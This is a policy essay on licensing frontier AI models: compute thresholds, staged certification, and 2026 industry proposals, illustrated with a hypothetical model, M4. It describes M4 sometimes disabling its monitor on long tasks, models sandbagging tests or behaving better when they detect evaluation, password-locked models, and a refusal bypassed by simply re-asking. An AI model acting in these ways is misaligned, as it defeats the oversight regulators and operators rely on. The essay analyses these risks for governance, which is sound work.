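Computation has the advantage that a developer can calculate it before training begins, so an agency could ask for an application before then. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that the chips perform. For pretraining, the first stage, in which a language model learns to predict text, the total is roughly six times the number of parameters in use times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. If Marlow plans a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, it will need about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. About 3,900 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed would take three months to perform them.

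In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues suggested using the amount of computation used in training as an initial filter for which models to regulate. They expected regulators to refine it, since good data and new algorithms can also produce a leading model. They wanted rules for models that could have dangerous capabilities, not just those known to have them, because much of the safety work has to happen before anyone knows what a model can do. The drawback is that a computation threshold also covers large models that turn out to be mediocre.

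A capability trigger depends on what the model can do, such as how many hacking tasks it completes in testing, so it also covers small but efficient models. But nobody can test a model before it exists, so this trigger can't determine whether Marlow needs a license to start training M4. A developer that wants to stay below the threshold can also test carelessly, and a misaligned model might underperform on purpose.

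Revenue and research spending appear in company accounts, and using them as criteria keeps university groups and start-ups out of the regime. But they are weak indicators of danger, because a company can train a powerful model before it has sold anything.

### Anthropic's thresholds

The Advanced AI Framework, proposed in June 2026 by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, would cover developers that use more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development (Anthropic, 2026). The framework would let the government block some dangerous deployments without requiring permission for every model, but a licensing law could use the same thresholds.

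If Marlow earned $700 million from AI and used 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train M4, the rules would cover the company. A competitor with an equally large model, $90 million in AI revenue and a research budget of $400 million would be exempt. So would a company with $5 billion in AI revenue whose largest model took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. A laboratory with no products and a $1.5 billion research budget would be covered if it trained a large enough model, which is presumably why the proposal counts spending as well as revenue.

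Because the money test already protects small firms, lawmakers can set the computation threshold fairly low. But that test exempts Marlow's competitor, whose model may be just as dangerous as M4.

Anthropic acknowledges that the computation needed for a dangerous model may fall, and that a capability threshold may make sense later. It proposes that an agency review the criteria at least once a year.

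### How a computation threshold ages

Better algorithms and training data let developers reach the same capability with less computation each year. If the computation needed falls by a factor of *r* every year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is:

t = 1 / log₁₀ r years

A widely used 2024 estimate puts *r* at 3, which gives about 2.1 years. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations in January 2027 would take 10²⁵ in early 2029.

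A more recent essay from the research group Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, suggests a faster fall, with a best guess of about tenfold a year across all stages of training. At that rate, the same drop takes one year. The 80% range is wide, from 2 to 50 times a year, partly because companies seldom publish how much computation they use for training.

Companies that are catching up may gain efficiency even faster. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the research nonprofit MIRI, tracks the models that set new lows for the computation used to reach each level of capability. The computation needed to reach a given level fell at a median rate of 16-fold a year, or about 60-fold in an average that gave some levels more weight.

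| Yearly fall in training computation | Where the rate comes from | Time from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | The 2024 estimate, for pretraining only | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 1 year |
| 16-fold | MIRI's median | 10 months |
| 50-fold | High end of Epoch AI's range | 7 months |

Estimates of falling AI prices measure the cost of running a finished model on test questions, not the computation needed to train it. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) put the fall at five- to tenfold a year. Cheaper chips and competition between sellers can lower the cost of running a model even if training takes as much computation as before.

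A threshold of 10²⁶ operations already misses some leading models. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he also said that the lower threshold of 10²⁵ might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company thinks it trains more efficiently. The forum user backslashN noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the totals include the later stages of training, and a reply pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded 10²⁶.

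Smaller companies can pretrain competitive models with fewer than even 10²⁵ operations. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports matching the pretrained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, with about 50 times less computation and for roughly $0.5 million. A run ten times larger, costing about $4 million, beat every publicly available open pretrained model at predicting text. Magic compares the smaller run's computation to half of GPT-3's pretraining, which implies about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations for the larger run, or a sixth of Anthropic's 10²⁵ threshold. Turning such a model into a capable agent takes further training, which might bring the total above 10²⁵.

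Lawmakers could keep lowering the compute threshold, but not for long. If it had to fall tenfold each year, a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would drop to 10²³ after two years, which is less than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

A fixed threshold also becomes too broad as models use more computation. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. As other developers follow, a threshold that once covered only a few companies will cover many whose models are unremarkable by then. However, some new models use less computation than their predecessors. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes the drop to OpenAI's decision, under time pressure, to scale up the later stages of training on a smaller model.

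### Measuring capability instead

The thresholds become outdated because computation is only a rough substitute for capability. One remedy is to measure capability directly. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers compare their models by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. He intended this for voluntary limits, but a regulator could use the same measure to decide which models need permission. It would be available before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results.

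Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disagreed about the choice of measure. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* calls loss an excellent research tool but identifies three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. A Chinese report on the post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives the details.

Loss does not reflect what a model learns in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902), but o3 was more capable, scoring 149 to GPT-4.5's 137 on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index. A licensing trigger set between the two losses would have covered GPT-4.5 but exempted o3, even though o3 was more capable.

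Developers could also make their loss look worse with almost no harm to their business, for example by changing the final stage of pretraining, because customers do not pay for a low loss. To get a worse score on a capability index, by contrast, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie.

Kaplan's remaining objection, which concerns misalignment, is that a limit only on pretraining would probably lead developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning on smaller models, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. Anthropic put four Claude models through the later stages of training at the same time, then ran automated audits for misaligned behavior. The smallest model scored 3.19 and the largest 2.67, where lower is better. Kaplan considers this preliminary. The largest model also showed the most evaluation awareness (recognition that it is in a test),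 so its lower score may partly reflect better behavior under observation.

A trigger based on loss would also be hard to plan around. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. 机器之心 reported that capability scores did not speed up nearly as much. If a regulator had set a loss limit in 2025 based on the earlier trend, models would have crossed it much sooner than expected.

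Using computation first and capability second would probably work better. A low computation threshold could determine which developers must report their plans and run tests, and the test results could determine which models need approval. Marlow would then know before training M4 that it had to report the model. A small distilled model could still need approval if tests showed it was dangerous, provided the reporting duty also covered Marlow's smaller models.

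### When a changed model counts as a new one

Marlow may want to change M4 soon after the agency approves it. The FAA counts a change to an aircraft as major if it appreciably affects weight, balance, strength, reliability or other characteristics that matter for airworthiness. A company that makes a major change to another maker's aircraft also needs approval, such as a supplemental certificate for converting passenger jets into freighters.

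An AI law could copy both rules, but it would be harder to tell which changes are major. Nobody can reliably predict how further training will change a model's behavior, whereas an engineer can calculate how adding a cargo door will affect an aircraft's fuselage.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, usually takes a tiny fraction of the original computation. A law that counted only this added computation would exempt almost every fine-tuned model, but counting the original training as well would cover thousands of harmless variants. The amount of added computation also doesn't reliably indicate the risk. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and Kaplan warns that a flawed reward in even one of them can amplify misaligned behavior, according to 机器之心.

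Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the computation. If that ratio held for M4, a distilled copy would take 6 × 10²⁴ operations and fall below Anthropic's threshold, though the savings may well be smaller at the frontier. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes rules that apply only to models above the threshold, so Marlow could apparently release the copy without meeting them. Lawmakers could close this gap by adding the larger model's computation to the copy's total, but an outsider could still distill M4 by collecting its answers through a customer account. Anthropic's framework would have developers watch for such attempts and report them.

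Tools can greatly increase what a model can do without changing the model itself. Epoch AI lists a 2023 estimate that a single improvement made after pretraining usually helps as much as 5 to 30 times more training computation. If the agency approved M4 as a chatbot and Marlow then let it operate customers' computers, the agency would never have reviewed the version that could do the most harm. Running a model for longer raises a similar problem. M4 was honest on hour-long tasks but sometimes disabled its monitor on week-long ones, so an approval based on the short tasks should not extend to the long ones.

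The agency could approve M4 only for certain tools and for tasks up to a set running time, much as an aircraft's certificate limits its weight and speed. Marlow would have to apply again before going beyond those limits.

For changes to the model itself, a licensing law could borrow Anthropic's test. A developer would have to publish a new safety report if a model is materially more capable in a risk area than any the developer has deployed, or has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model. This test works better for misuse than for misalignment. A retrained M4 could be no more capable than the original, have the same safeguards and still have learned to deceive its operators. To catch that, an agency would have to require a short set of behavior tests for every new version, with a full review if the results got worse.

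### Developers out of reach

A government can bar a foreign company from selling access to its model in the country until the company has a license. This gives the government little leverage over a company that publishes its model's weights abroad for free. The government could forbid businesses to use an unapproved open-weight model, but it would struggle to stop individuals from downloading it or criminals from running it. Anthropic's revenue test may not cover such a company either, because the company may earn little from a model it gives away. Even the US government's voluntary review of frontier models reportedly did not include open ones as of August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

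International agreements could extend the rules to foreign developers, and many proposals for them rely on monitoring large data centers. backslashN saw Anthropic's disclosure about training computation as bad news for these proposals, because developers may be able to train dangerous models on computers too small for anyone to monitor. An undeclared training run would also be easy to hide among the other work of a very large data center. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known one has the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. At 40% of top speed, it could perform 10²⁵ operations in under five hours.

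Most estimates from 2026 place open-weight models roughly four to seven months behind the best closed ones. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. The UK government's AI Security Institute had tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, that summer. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of about four months on short hacking tasks and seven on long simulated attacks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. On a broad index of capabilities, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

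How far open models lag depends partly on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train their models toward public questions, so the longer estimate may be more accurate. The US government's testing center, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

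### What a lag is good for

Supporters of licensing can reply that even a few months' lag is useful. AISI describes it as a window in which defenders can use the best closed models to prepare before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. For misalignment, developers and regulators could use the time to learn what goes wrong. If required tests reveal that M4 disables its monitor on long projects, Marlow can look for a fix and the agency can publish the test before an open-weight developer has a model that can do the same.

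This reply is convincing if the problem first appears in a licensed model, someone finds it there, and other developers can quickly adopt the solution. But those developers may choose not to adopt it. An open-weight developer outside the law has no duty to run the agency's test, and anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got past the refusal just by asking a few more times.

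Some preparations also take longer than the lag. Anthropic points out that stockpiles and hardened infrastructure take years to build. Even when a solution exists, it may not reach people in time. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes, but users had not yet received the updates.

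A slow approval process could also take longer than open-weight developers need to catch up. Suppose M4 spends eight months in review and open-weight developers are six months behind. By the time the agency approves M4, anyone can download an equally capable model that no regulator has examined. The review might slow developers who depend on distilling M4's answers, but those who can train a comparable model on their own would have no reason to wait.

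## The approval procedure, from before training to after release

Once a law covers M4, lawmakers still have to decide when Marlow must seek approval. Release is the obvious point, and a law that required approval only then would be the simplest to write. Anderljung and colleagues distinguished licenses for development from licenses for deployment, which come later. When an agency licenses development, it can judge only plans, because the model does not exist yet. It can test the finished model before licensing deployment, but a good deal may have happened to that model by the time the developer applies.

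### What can happen before release

Say Marlow finishes training M4 in March and wants to release it in September. For those six months, M4 sits on Marlow's servers as a large file of numbers, called its weights. A thief who copies the file gets the model without the filters and monitors that Marlow runs around it. If M4 is misaligned, the stolen copy is too, and the thief probably knows less about the problem than Marlow does. If an agency rejects M4 in September, it can't do anything about a copy stolen in April. *Certified Safe* cites research by RAND, a policy institute that in 2024 found developers' security inadequate and doubted that even heavy spending would keep out the best-equipped states.

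Marlow's own staff will also want to use M4 as soon as it works, especially to help build M5. They may give it access to things no customer would, such as the monitoring software's code or M5's training data. If one of M4's first long projects is to maintain the monitoring software, which M4 sometimes switches off, the harm could come months before Marlow applies for anything. Marlow might also decide that M4 is worth more as a private research tool than as a product, in which case an approval requirement at release would never apply to it.

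Anderljung and colleagues recommended a risk assessment before training, partly because dangerous abilities can appear without warning and a model can spread quickly once it exists.

### Permission to train

*Certified Safe* contains the fullest published design for such a procedure. It adapts the steps of aircraft certification and gives every decision to an imaginary agency, the Federal AI Administration. In the first step, the developer only reports how much computation it plans to use. A model above 10²⁶ operations enters the process, and the agency can also include a slightly smaller model or one with an unusual design. Marlow plans to use 2 × 10²⁶ operations for M4, so it must apply for a training authorization.

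For a project of this size, the agency appoints a board of its own senior officials and inspectors and independent experts in machine learning. The board oversees M4 throughout the procedure and makes the decision at each gate. Marlow's application describes the model's architecture, training data and training schedule, and where Marlow intends to deploy it. Marlow must also show that its safety measures are in place and that its data centers are secure enough.

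The level of security required depends on how capable Marlow expects M4 to become. Marlow predicts a range for M4's score on each of several named tests at several checkpoints, which are saved versions of the unfinished model, and the board examines the reasoning behind these predictions. If Marlow expects M4 to become skilled at hacking, it must train M4 in a data center that can withstand stronger attackers, with safety measures that would still suffice if M4 turned out somewhat more capable than predicted. Marlow has a reason to forecast honestly, because it would pay for unnecessary protection if its forecast were too high, and the board might halt the training if it were too low.

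A developer could avoid this approval step by training in secret. *Certified Safe* rates that as a minor problem, because in 2024 few data centers could handle such a training run and a federal order required their owners to report them. That rating looks too optimistic, because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and a developer could now hide such a run among the other work at the largest data centers.

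The board can learn little about misalignment from even an honest application, because nobody can observe what M4 does with its monitor before M4 exists. The authorization mainly protects against theft and careless training, and it lets the agency watch what follows.

### Monitored training and the certification basis

While M4 trains, Marlow tests each checkpoint and compares the scores with its forecast. Suppose it predicted that M4 would solve 30% to 40% of a set of hacking tasks by the halfway point, and M4 solves 60%. Marlow has to revise its later predictions and, if those for the finished model are now much higher, tighten its security. It doesn't have to explain why M4 beat the forecast, which may be impossible, but it can regain the board's confidence if the revised predictions come true. The board can also pause the run. *Certified Safe* gives the example of a model that matches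 the best existing ones after a third of its training and is still expected to improve a lot.

The forecasts are about M4's capabilities, and a model can meet all of them while learning to deceive its operators. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that a model might behave well in training but badly afterwards, and would require safety measures that check for this. It suggests running cheap tests very frequently and the full set less often. The tests take time and money, so Marlow may be tempted to skip some between inspections.

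During the same months, the agency leads work on M4's certification basis (its list of requirements), and Marlow leads work on the plan of experiments to test whether M4 meets them. One requirement might be that M4 leaves its monitor running in every one of 3,000 simulated week-long projects. The plan would describe the projects, give the schedule and name the observers.

The list depends on the intended use. A tool for a few trusted employees might need fewer tests for social bias than a public chatbot. The agency may also add requirements based on what turns up in training, much as the FAA added 32 special conditions for the Airbus A380. For example, if checkpoints suggest M4 will be able to browse the web unaided, the agency might require it to obey the instructions websites publish for automated visitors.

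This step fails if the list leaves something out. Aviation rules include a way for a flight attendant to enter the cockpit if the pilots are incapacitated, because somebody anticipated that danger. Nobody can yet reliably anticipate the dangers of frontier models, and regulators may assume that the worst future accident will resemble the worst past one. If the list for M4 covered only hour-long tasks, M4 would satisfy every item, and the board would have extensive evidence for the wrong conclusion about its safety. *Certified Safe* therefore suggests that early lists rely more on broad principles, with precise rules added as the agency gains experience.

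### Tests and findings

When training ends, Marlow runs the planned experiments and sends in the results as they arrive, so the agency can start checking before the last test is done. The testers must try to draw out M4's worst behavior with any method its future users could use.

For requirements too broad for a single test, Marlow submits a safety case in the form of a tree of claims. The top claim might be that M4 will not escape monitoring in customers' projects. The narrower claims under it, each with its own evidence, might include that M4 does not tamper with the monitor in realistic tests and that a second monitor would catch it if it did. The board looks for weak evidence and for gaps between the claims.

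The agency also gets full access to the model, including its weights. It repeats a sample of the experiments, preferably without telling Marlow in advance which ones, and can run its own private tests. If the agency takes a copy of the model to do this, the model could be stolen from the agency as well as from Marlow.

If M4 misses a requirement, the board can ask for more evidence or conclude that M4 cannot meet it in its present form. Marlow can then retrain M4, which means repeating much of the testing, or ask for a narrower permission. Stopping M4 from disabling its monitor would take three months, whereas Marlow could drop week-long projects from the application immediately. *Certified Safe* expects that applicants may prefer to narrow the permission. That is reasonable if the limit holds in practice. However, even if Marlow cuts off every job after an hour, a customer can string a hundred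 one-hour jobs together and recreate the situation that the board refused to approve.

Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with software that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not on the road. It gave regulators technical-sounding excuses for the discrepancy until August 2015, when an employee ignored instructions and told them the truth. An AI company could deceive regulators in a similar way. Researchers have shown that a developer can train a "password-locked" model, which acts less capable than it is until someone enters the password. A company could also submit one model and deploy another, so the agency has to establish that the model it supervised in training, the one it tested and the one customers use are all the same. *Certified Safe* points to research on ways of verifying this but still counts swapped models, along with secret internal use, among the hardest enforcement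 problems.

Its main remedy for secret use is to protect and reward whistleblowers, who have helped regulators in other industries. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, awarded them more than $500 million in 2021. But an employee can report only what someone at the company knows. If M4 behaves better when it detects a test, it could mislead the board as Volkswagen's software misled regulators, without anyone at Marlow knowing.

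### The deployment card and later duties

If the board is satisfied, Marlow receives a model deployment card, which lists the permitted uses of M4 and makes all others illegal. The card for M4 might allow jobs of up to an hour, run from named data centers with the monitor switched on. It can also require emergency shutdown procedures and outside monitoring. Internal use counts as deployment, so Marlow's engineers may not put M4 to work until the card covers them. Enforcing this rule would take some care, because an engineer who asks M4 to debug the software used to test it is both testing the model and using it.

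A second document sets out what Marlow must do afterwards. Marlow and the agency retest M4 from time to time with the newest tools. Marlow reports accidents and near misses to a central database, and inspectors visit to check that Marlow is following the card. The agency can fine the company, or suspend or revoke the approval. Marlow does not have to renew the approval regularly, because newer models will soon overtake M4.

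Patches are a weak point in the procedure. If users find a way to get dangerous help from M4, Marlow can train the model further to close the gap. It can keep M4 in service meanwhile, provided it notifies the agency. If the change is significant, a sample of M4's behavior is tested afterward. A patch that introduced a worse problem could therefore reach customers before anyone noticed. Halting the service for every patch would prevent this but discourage Marlow from fixing known problems quickly.

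### Who decides under the current proposals

Under *Certified Safe*, Marlow may not proceed until the agency approves. The proposals that leading AI companies published in 2026 would mostly let developers proceed by default.

OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal law on June 2, 2026. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reproduces it and comments on each provision. Once the US government's testing center, CAISI, has enough staff and expertise, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block anything. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, for example because it lacked staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

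If CAISI caught M4 disabling its monitor, Marlow could still release M4, but it would have to publish what CAISI found and explain why it went ahead. Some executives would back down rather than do that, and the prospect of lawsuits would add to the pressure. Khan accepts that disclosure and lawsuits would work for most of the framework but thinks they are weakest against catastrophic harm, which neither can undo. She also objects to the deadline rule, which grants permission automatically if CAISI misses its deadline and so removes even this obstacle when CAISI is busiest. A draft House bill implies a budget of about $100 million a year for CAISI, and she expects CAISI to struggle to compete with companies for experts. One remedy she suggests is a limited extension when CAISI misses a deadline, instead of automatic permission. For models in use inside the company, the blueprint relies on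 periodic assessments by outside organizations.

Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework eight days later. Under the framework, a developer could release a model without asking permission, but an agency could act if it found any of four violations. Three concern the process: the developer has not published the required reports and evaluations, the evaluator was not independent or qualified, or the evaluator had too little time or access. The fourth is that the developer's own risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe from the models as deployed, even with their safeguards. The agency could then seek fines or a ban on deploying further covered models until the developer corrects the violation. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on a model already in use.

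Anthropic presents these powers as options, along with several ways to restrain them. Lawmakers might require the agency to sue and leave the remedy to a court, with a faster procedure or temporary orders when a catastrophe seems imminent. They might also bar the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. The agency then could not act if the evaluator called M4's risk "moderate", even if the agency's own scientists thought it was severe. Marlow's own report can also trigger the fourth violation, which gives Marlow a reason to describe the risk mildly. The framework would prohibit misleading statements, but a court may find it hard to say when an optimistic judgment becomes misleading.

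Under the framework, developers would not need approval to use a model internally, but they would have to publish a risk report at least every six months. The report would have to cover internal models that are substantially riskier than the ones they sell. Marlow could therefore use M4 internally for months before the model appeared in a report. If M4 deceived Marlow to get around monitoring in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, Marlow would have 15 days to tell the agency. That duty excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it, so the 4 cases in Marlow's 200 test projects might not count as an incident. Marlow would still have to publish a summary of the test results.

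In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further than the company's framework in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He rejects a general pause but outlines principles for a law under which developers would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally. The government could block a training run, internal deployment or release that posed an unacceptable risk, but would have to follow a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports this power but expects contested judgment calls whatever the procedure, because the science of assessing AI risk is so immature.

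Amodei would also have an agency set capability thresholds that models may not pass without matching improvements in safety and security. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, calls the combination close to a license to train. The law would have to settle whether Marlow must stop at a threshold until the agency confirmed its safeguards, which would make it a license, or could continue until the agency objected, which would give the agency only a veto. OpenAI's leaders published an essay on the same day as Amodei's that also called for limits on capability, but according to Parekh it gave the government no role in enforcing them.

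Under one of Amodei's rules, which would apply without any decision by the agency, a company could not use a new model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days. The agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The effect on the overall pace would be modest, because Marlow's engineers would keep building M5 during the wait with the help of M4's predecessor. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, to estimate how much such waits would delay the point at which AI far surpasses people. For a 14-day wait, the estimate is 37 days.

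The wait may be a stronger safeguard than those figures suggest. In 60 days, Marlow's testers could run thousands of week-long projects in parallel, and they could catch M4 disabling its monitor before M4 had written any of M5's training code. But the rule as Amodei describes it covers only work that makes future models more capable. M4 could start managing Marlow's accounts or servers on the first day, unless the government used its power to block internal deployment.

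ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, an undated brief from a campaign group, proposes three kinds of license. Developers would need a license to train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and would have to submit plans for managing its risks, including how to shut it down. Companies that build applications on a licensed model would need their own license and would have to declare their purposes. Data centers capable of more than 10¹⁷ operations per second, or about a hundred H100 chips, would also need a license. A center of that size running at 40% of its top speed would take about eight years to perform 10²⁵ operations, so this requirement would cover many owners who could not train a frontier model on their own.

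The brief would also prohibit some capabilities and give a board the power to shut down dangerous models. Under Amodei's rule, Marlow would have to wait before using M4 to help build M5, while ControlAI would ban AI systems from developing or improving other AI systems at all. Companies have used models for routine parts of this work for years, so the ban would disrupt a lot of existing practice. How the licenses would apply to Marlow's other internal uses of M4 is less clear, because those uses might not count as applications.

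Only two of the five proposals clearly create licenses in the strict sense, which make it illegal to go ahead without permission.

| Proposal | What needs permission | What else the agency could do | If the agency does nothing | A license in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* | Training, internal use and release of each covered model | Pause training, fine, suspend or revoke approval | The developer waits | Yes |
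| ControlAI | Training, large data centers and applications | Shut down dangerous models | The applicant waits, but applications similar to licensed ones get automatic approval | Yes |
| Amodei | Nothing clearly, though a new model must wait before it helps build the next | Block training, internal use or release | Training and release go ahead, and the wait runs out | No, unless passing a capability threshold requires permission |
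| Anthropic | Nothing | Seek fines, bans on further models or limits on use | Release goes ahead | No |
| OpenAI | Nothing, though an evaluation must come before release | Recommend safeguards | Release goes ahead after the deadline | No |

A veto can work like a license in practice if developers are afraid to proceed before the agency responds. Conversely, ControlAI's automatic approvals could weaken its licensing requirement. If a retrained M4 behaved worse but had no new abilities, applications built on it could still be treated as similar to licensed ones.

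## Legal authority in the United States, China and the European Union

No US statute requires Marlow to get government approval before releasing M4 to American customers. China requires something close to approval for chatbots offered to the public, though its officials mostly examine the chatbot's answers. The European Union (EU) lets a developer release a frontier model without permission but can order it off the market afterwards.

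### Why an American license needs a statute

Federal agencies have only the powers that Congress gives them, and a president can't add to those powers by order. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills during the Korean War because no law authorized it. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* applies this principle to Executive Order 14409, which in June 2026 set up a voluntary review of frontier models. The article argues that courts would immediately block a mandatory version unless the government could point to at least a plausible statutory basis.

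An agency could try to find the power to require licenses in an existing law. The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine makes this difficult, because it requires an agency to show clear authorization from Congress when it claims a power of great economic and political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court rejected a reading of the Clean Air Act that would have let the Environmental Protection Agency shift electricity generation away from coal. In February 2026, the Court held that a 1977 emergency law allowing the president to "regulate" imports did not authorize tariffs.

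The FDA lost a similar case in 2000. It had claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996 because nicotine seemed to fit the legal definition of a drug. The Supreme Court disagreed, partly because Congress had passed tobacco laws for decades on the assumption that the FDA had no such power. Congress granted that power by statute in 2009. An agency that declared M4 to be a medical device or a consumer product would risk the same result. Some existing laws cover parts of the problem. Export controls apply to certain transfers abroad, and the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act to make developers report large training runs. But neither clearly lets an official delay a domestic release until a model passes a test.

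The wording of a new statute would matter more than it once did. For forty years, courts accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous law if the reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what the law means. Suppose Congress required approval for "models capable of catastrophic harm", and the agency applied the requirement to a small distilled copy of M4. Marlow could sue, and the judge would not have to defer to the agency's interpretation, although the agency's technical findings would still carry weight.

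Congress can avoid some of these disputes by explicitly giving the agency discretion, for example by telling it to set a computation threshold and revise it every year. A court would then ask only whether the agency had stayed within its instructions and properly explained its decision. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court confirmed that Congress may delegate such choices if it supplies a principle to guide them. An AI licensing law would depend heavily on a clause granting this discretion, because computation thresholds go out of date quickly.

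### If a model counts as speech

Even a clear statute would have to satisfy the First Amendment, which protects free speech. US courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, in which the government forbids expression in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1971 the government failed to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. But in 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped that case after others published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the danger justified the ban.

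The main precedent on licensing speech is about a film. Ronald Freedman, who ran a theater in Baltimore, showed a film without first submitting it to Maryland's censorship board, as state law required. The state admitted that the board would have approved the film, but it prosecuted him anyway. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court threw out his conviction because the procedure gave the board too much power. A state that wants to review films in advance must follow these rules:

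- The censor has to go to court to stop a film, and has to prove there that the Constitution does not protect it.
- Before a judge rules, the censor can hold up the film only for a short period set in advance.
- The court has to reach a final decision promptly.

In a 1971 case about obscene photographs that customs officers had seized, the Court read similar limits into the law, giving the government 14 days to start court proceedings and 60 days to finish them.

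These rules would reverse the burden of proof in approval regulation. The FDA can keep a drug off the market because the company has not shown that it is safe. Under the full *Freedman* rules, when the agency's review time ran out, it would have to allow M4's release or prove to a judge that M4 was dangerous. The agency would have some evidence if Marlow's testers had caught M4 disabling its monitor in 4 of 200 long projects, but none if nobody had run those projects. Frances Kelsey could not have kept thalidomide out of American pharmacies under such rules, because she had doubts about the evidence but no proof of harm.

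Courts might well require less. In a 1990 case about licenses for sexually oriented businesses in Dallas, the lead opinion required quick decisions and prompt court review but did not require the city to go to court and carry the burden of proof. In 2002 the Supreme Court required even less for permits to hold events in Chicago's parks. Because the rules applied regardless of what anyone planned to say, the city needed only clear standards and a way for applicants to challenge a refusal in court.

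An AI license could resemble either the park permit or the film board, depending on what the agency examines. A rule against M4 switching off monitoring software concerns what the model does, whatever opinions it expresses. A court would probably treat a rule about how M4 answers questions on politics or race much more harshly, because that rule concerns content. A licensing law aimed at misalignment is therefore less likely to be struck down than one that also tries to make chatbots fair or polite. Dangerous information, such as instructions for making a pathogen, is harder to classify because it is both content and a practical means of doing harm.

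US courts have not settled whether First Amendment limits on licensing speech apply to frontier models. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that source code for encryption software was speech, and that the government's export licensing rules were an invalid prior restraint because they lacked the procedural safeguards required by *Freedman v. Maryland*. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the court ruled. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. A third accepted in 2001 that code for copying DVDs was speech but upheld a ban on distributing it, because the law targeted what the code did.

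Model weights are a weaker candidate for protection as speech than source code, because programmers read code to learn from one another and nobody can read M4's weights that way. Still, posting weights for anyone to download looks a lot like publishing. The model's outputs may be treated differently from its weights. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's replies as protected speech at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Customers may have a right to receive what M4 writes, even if M4 has no rights of its own.

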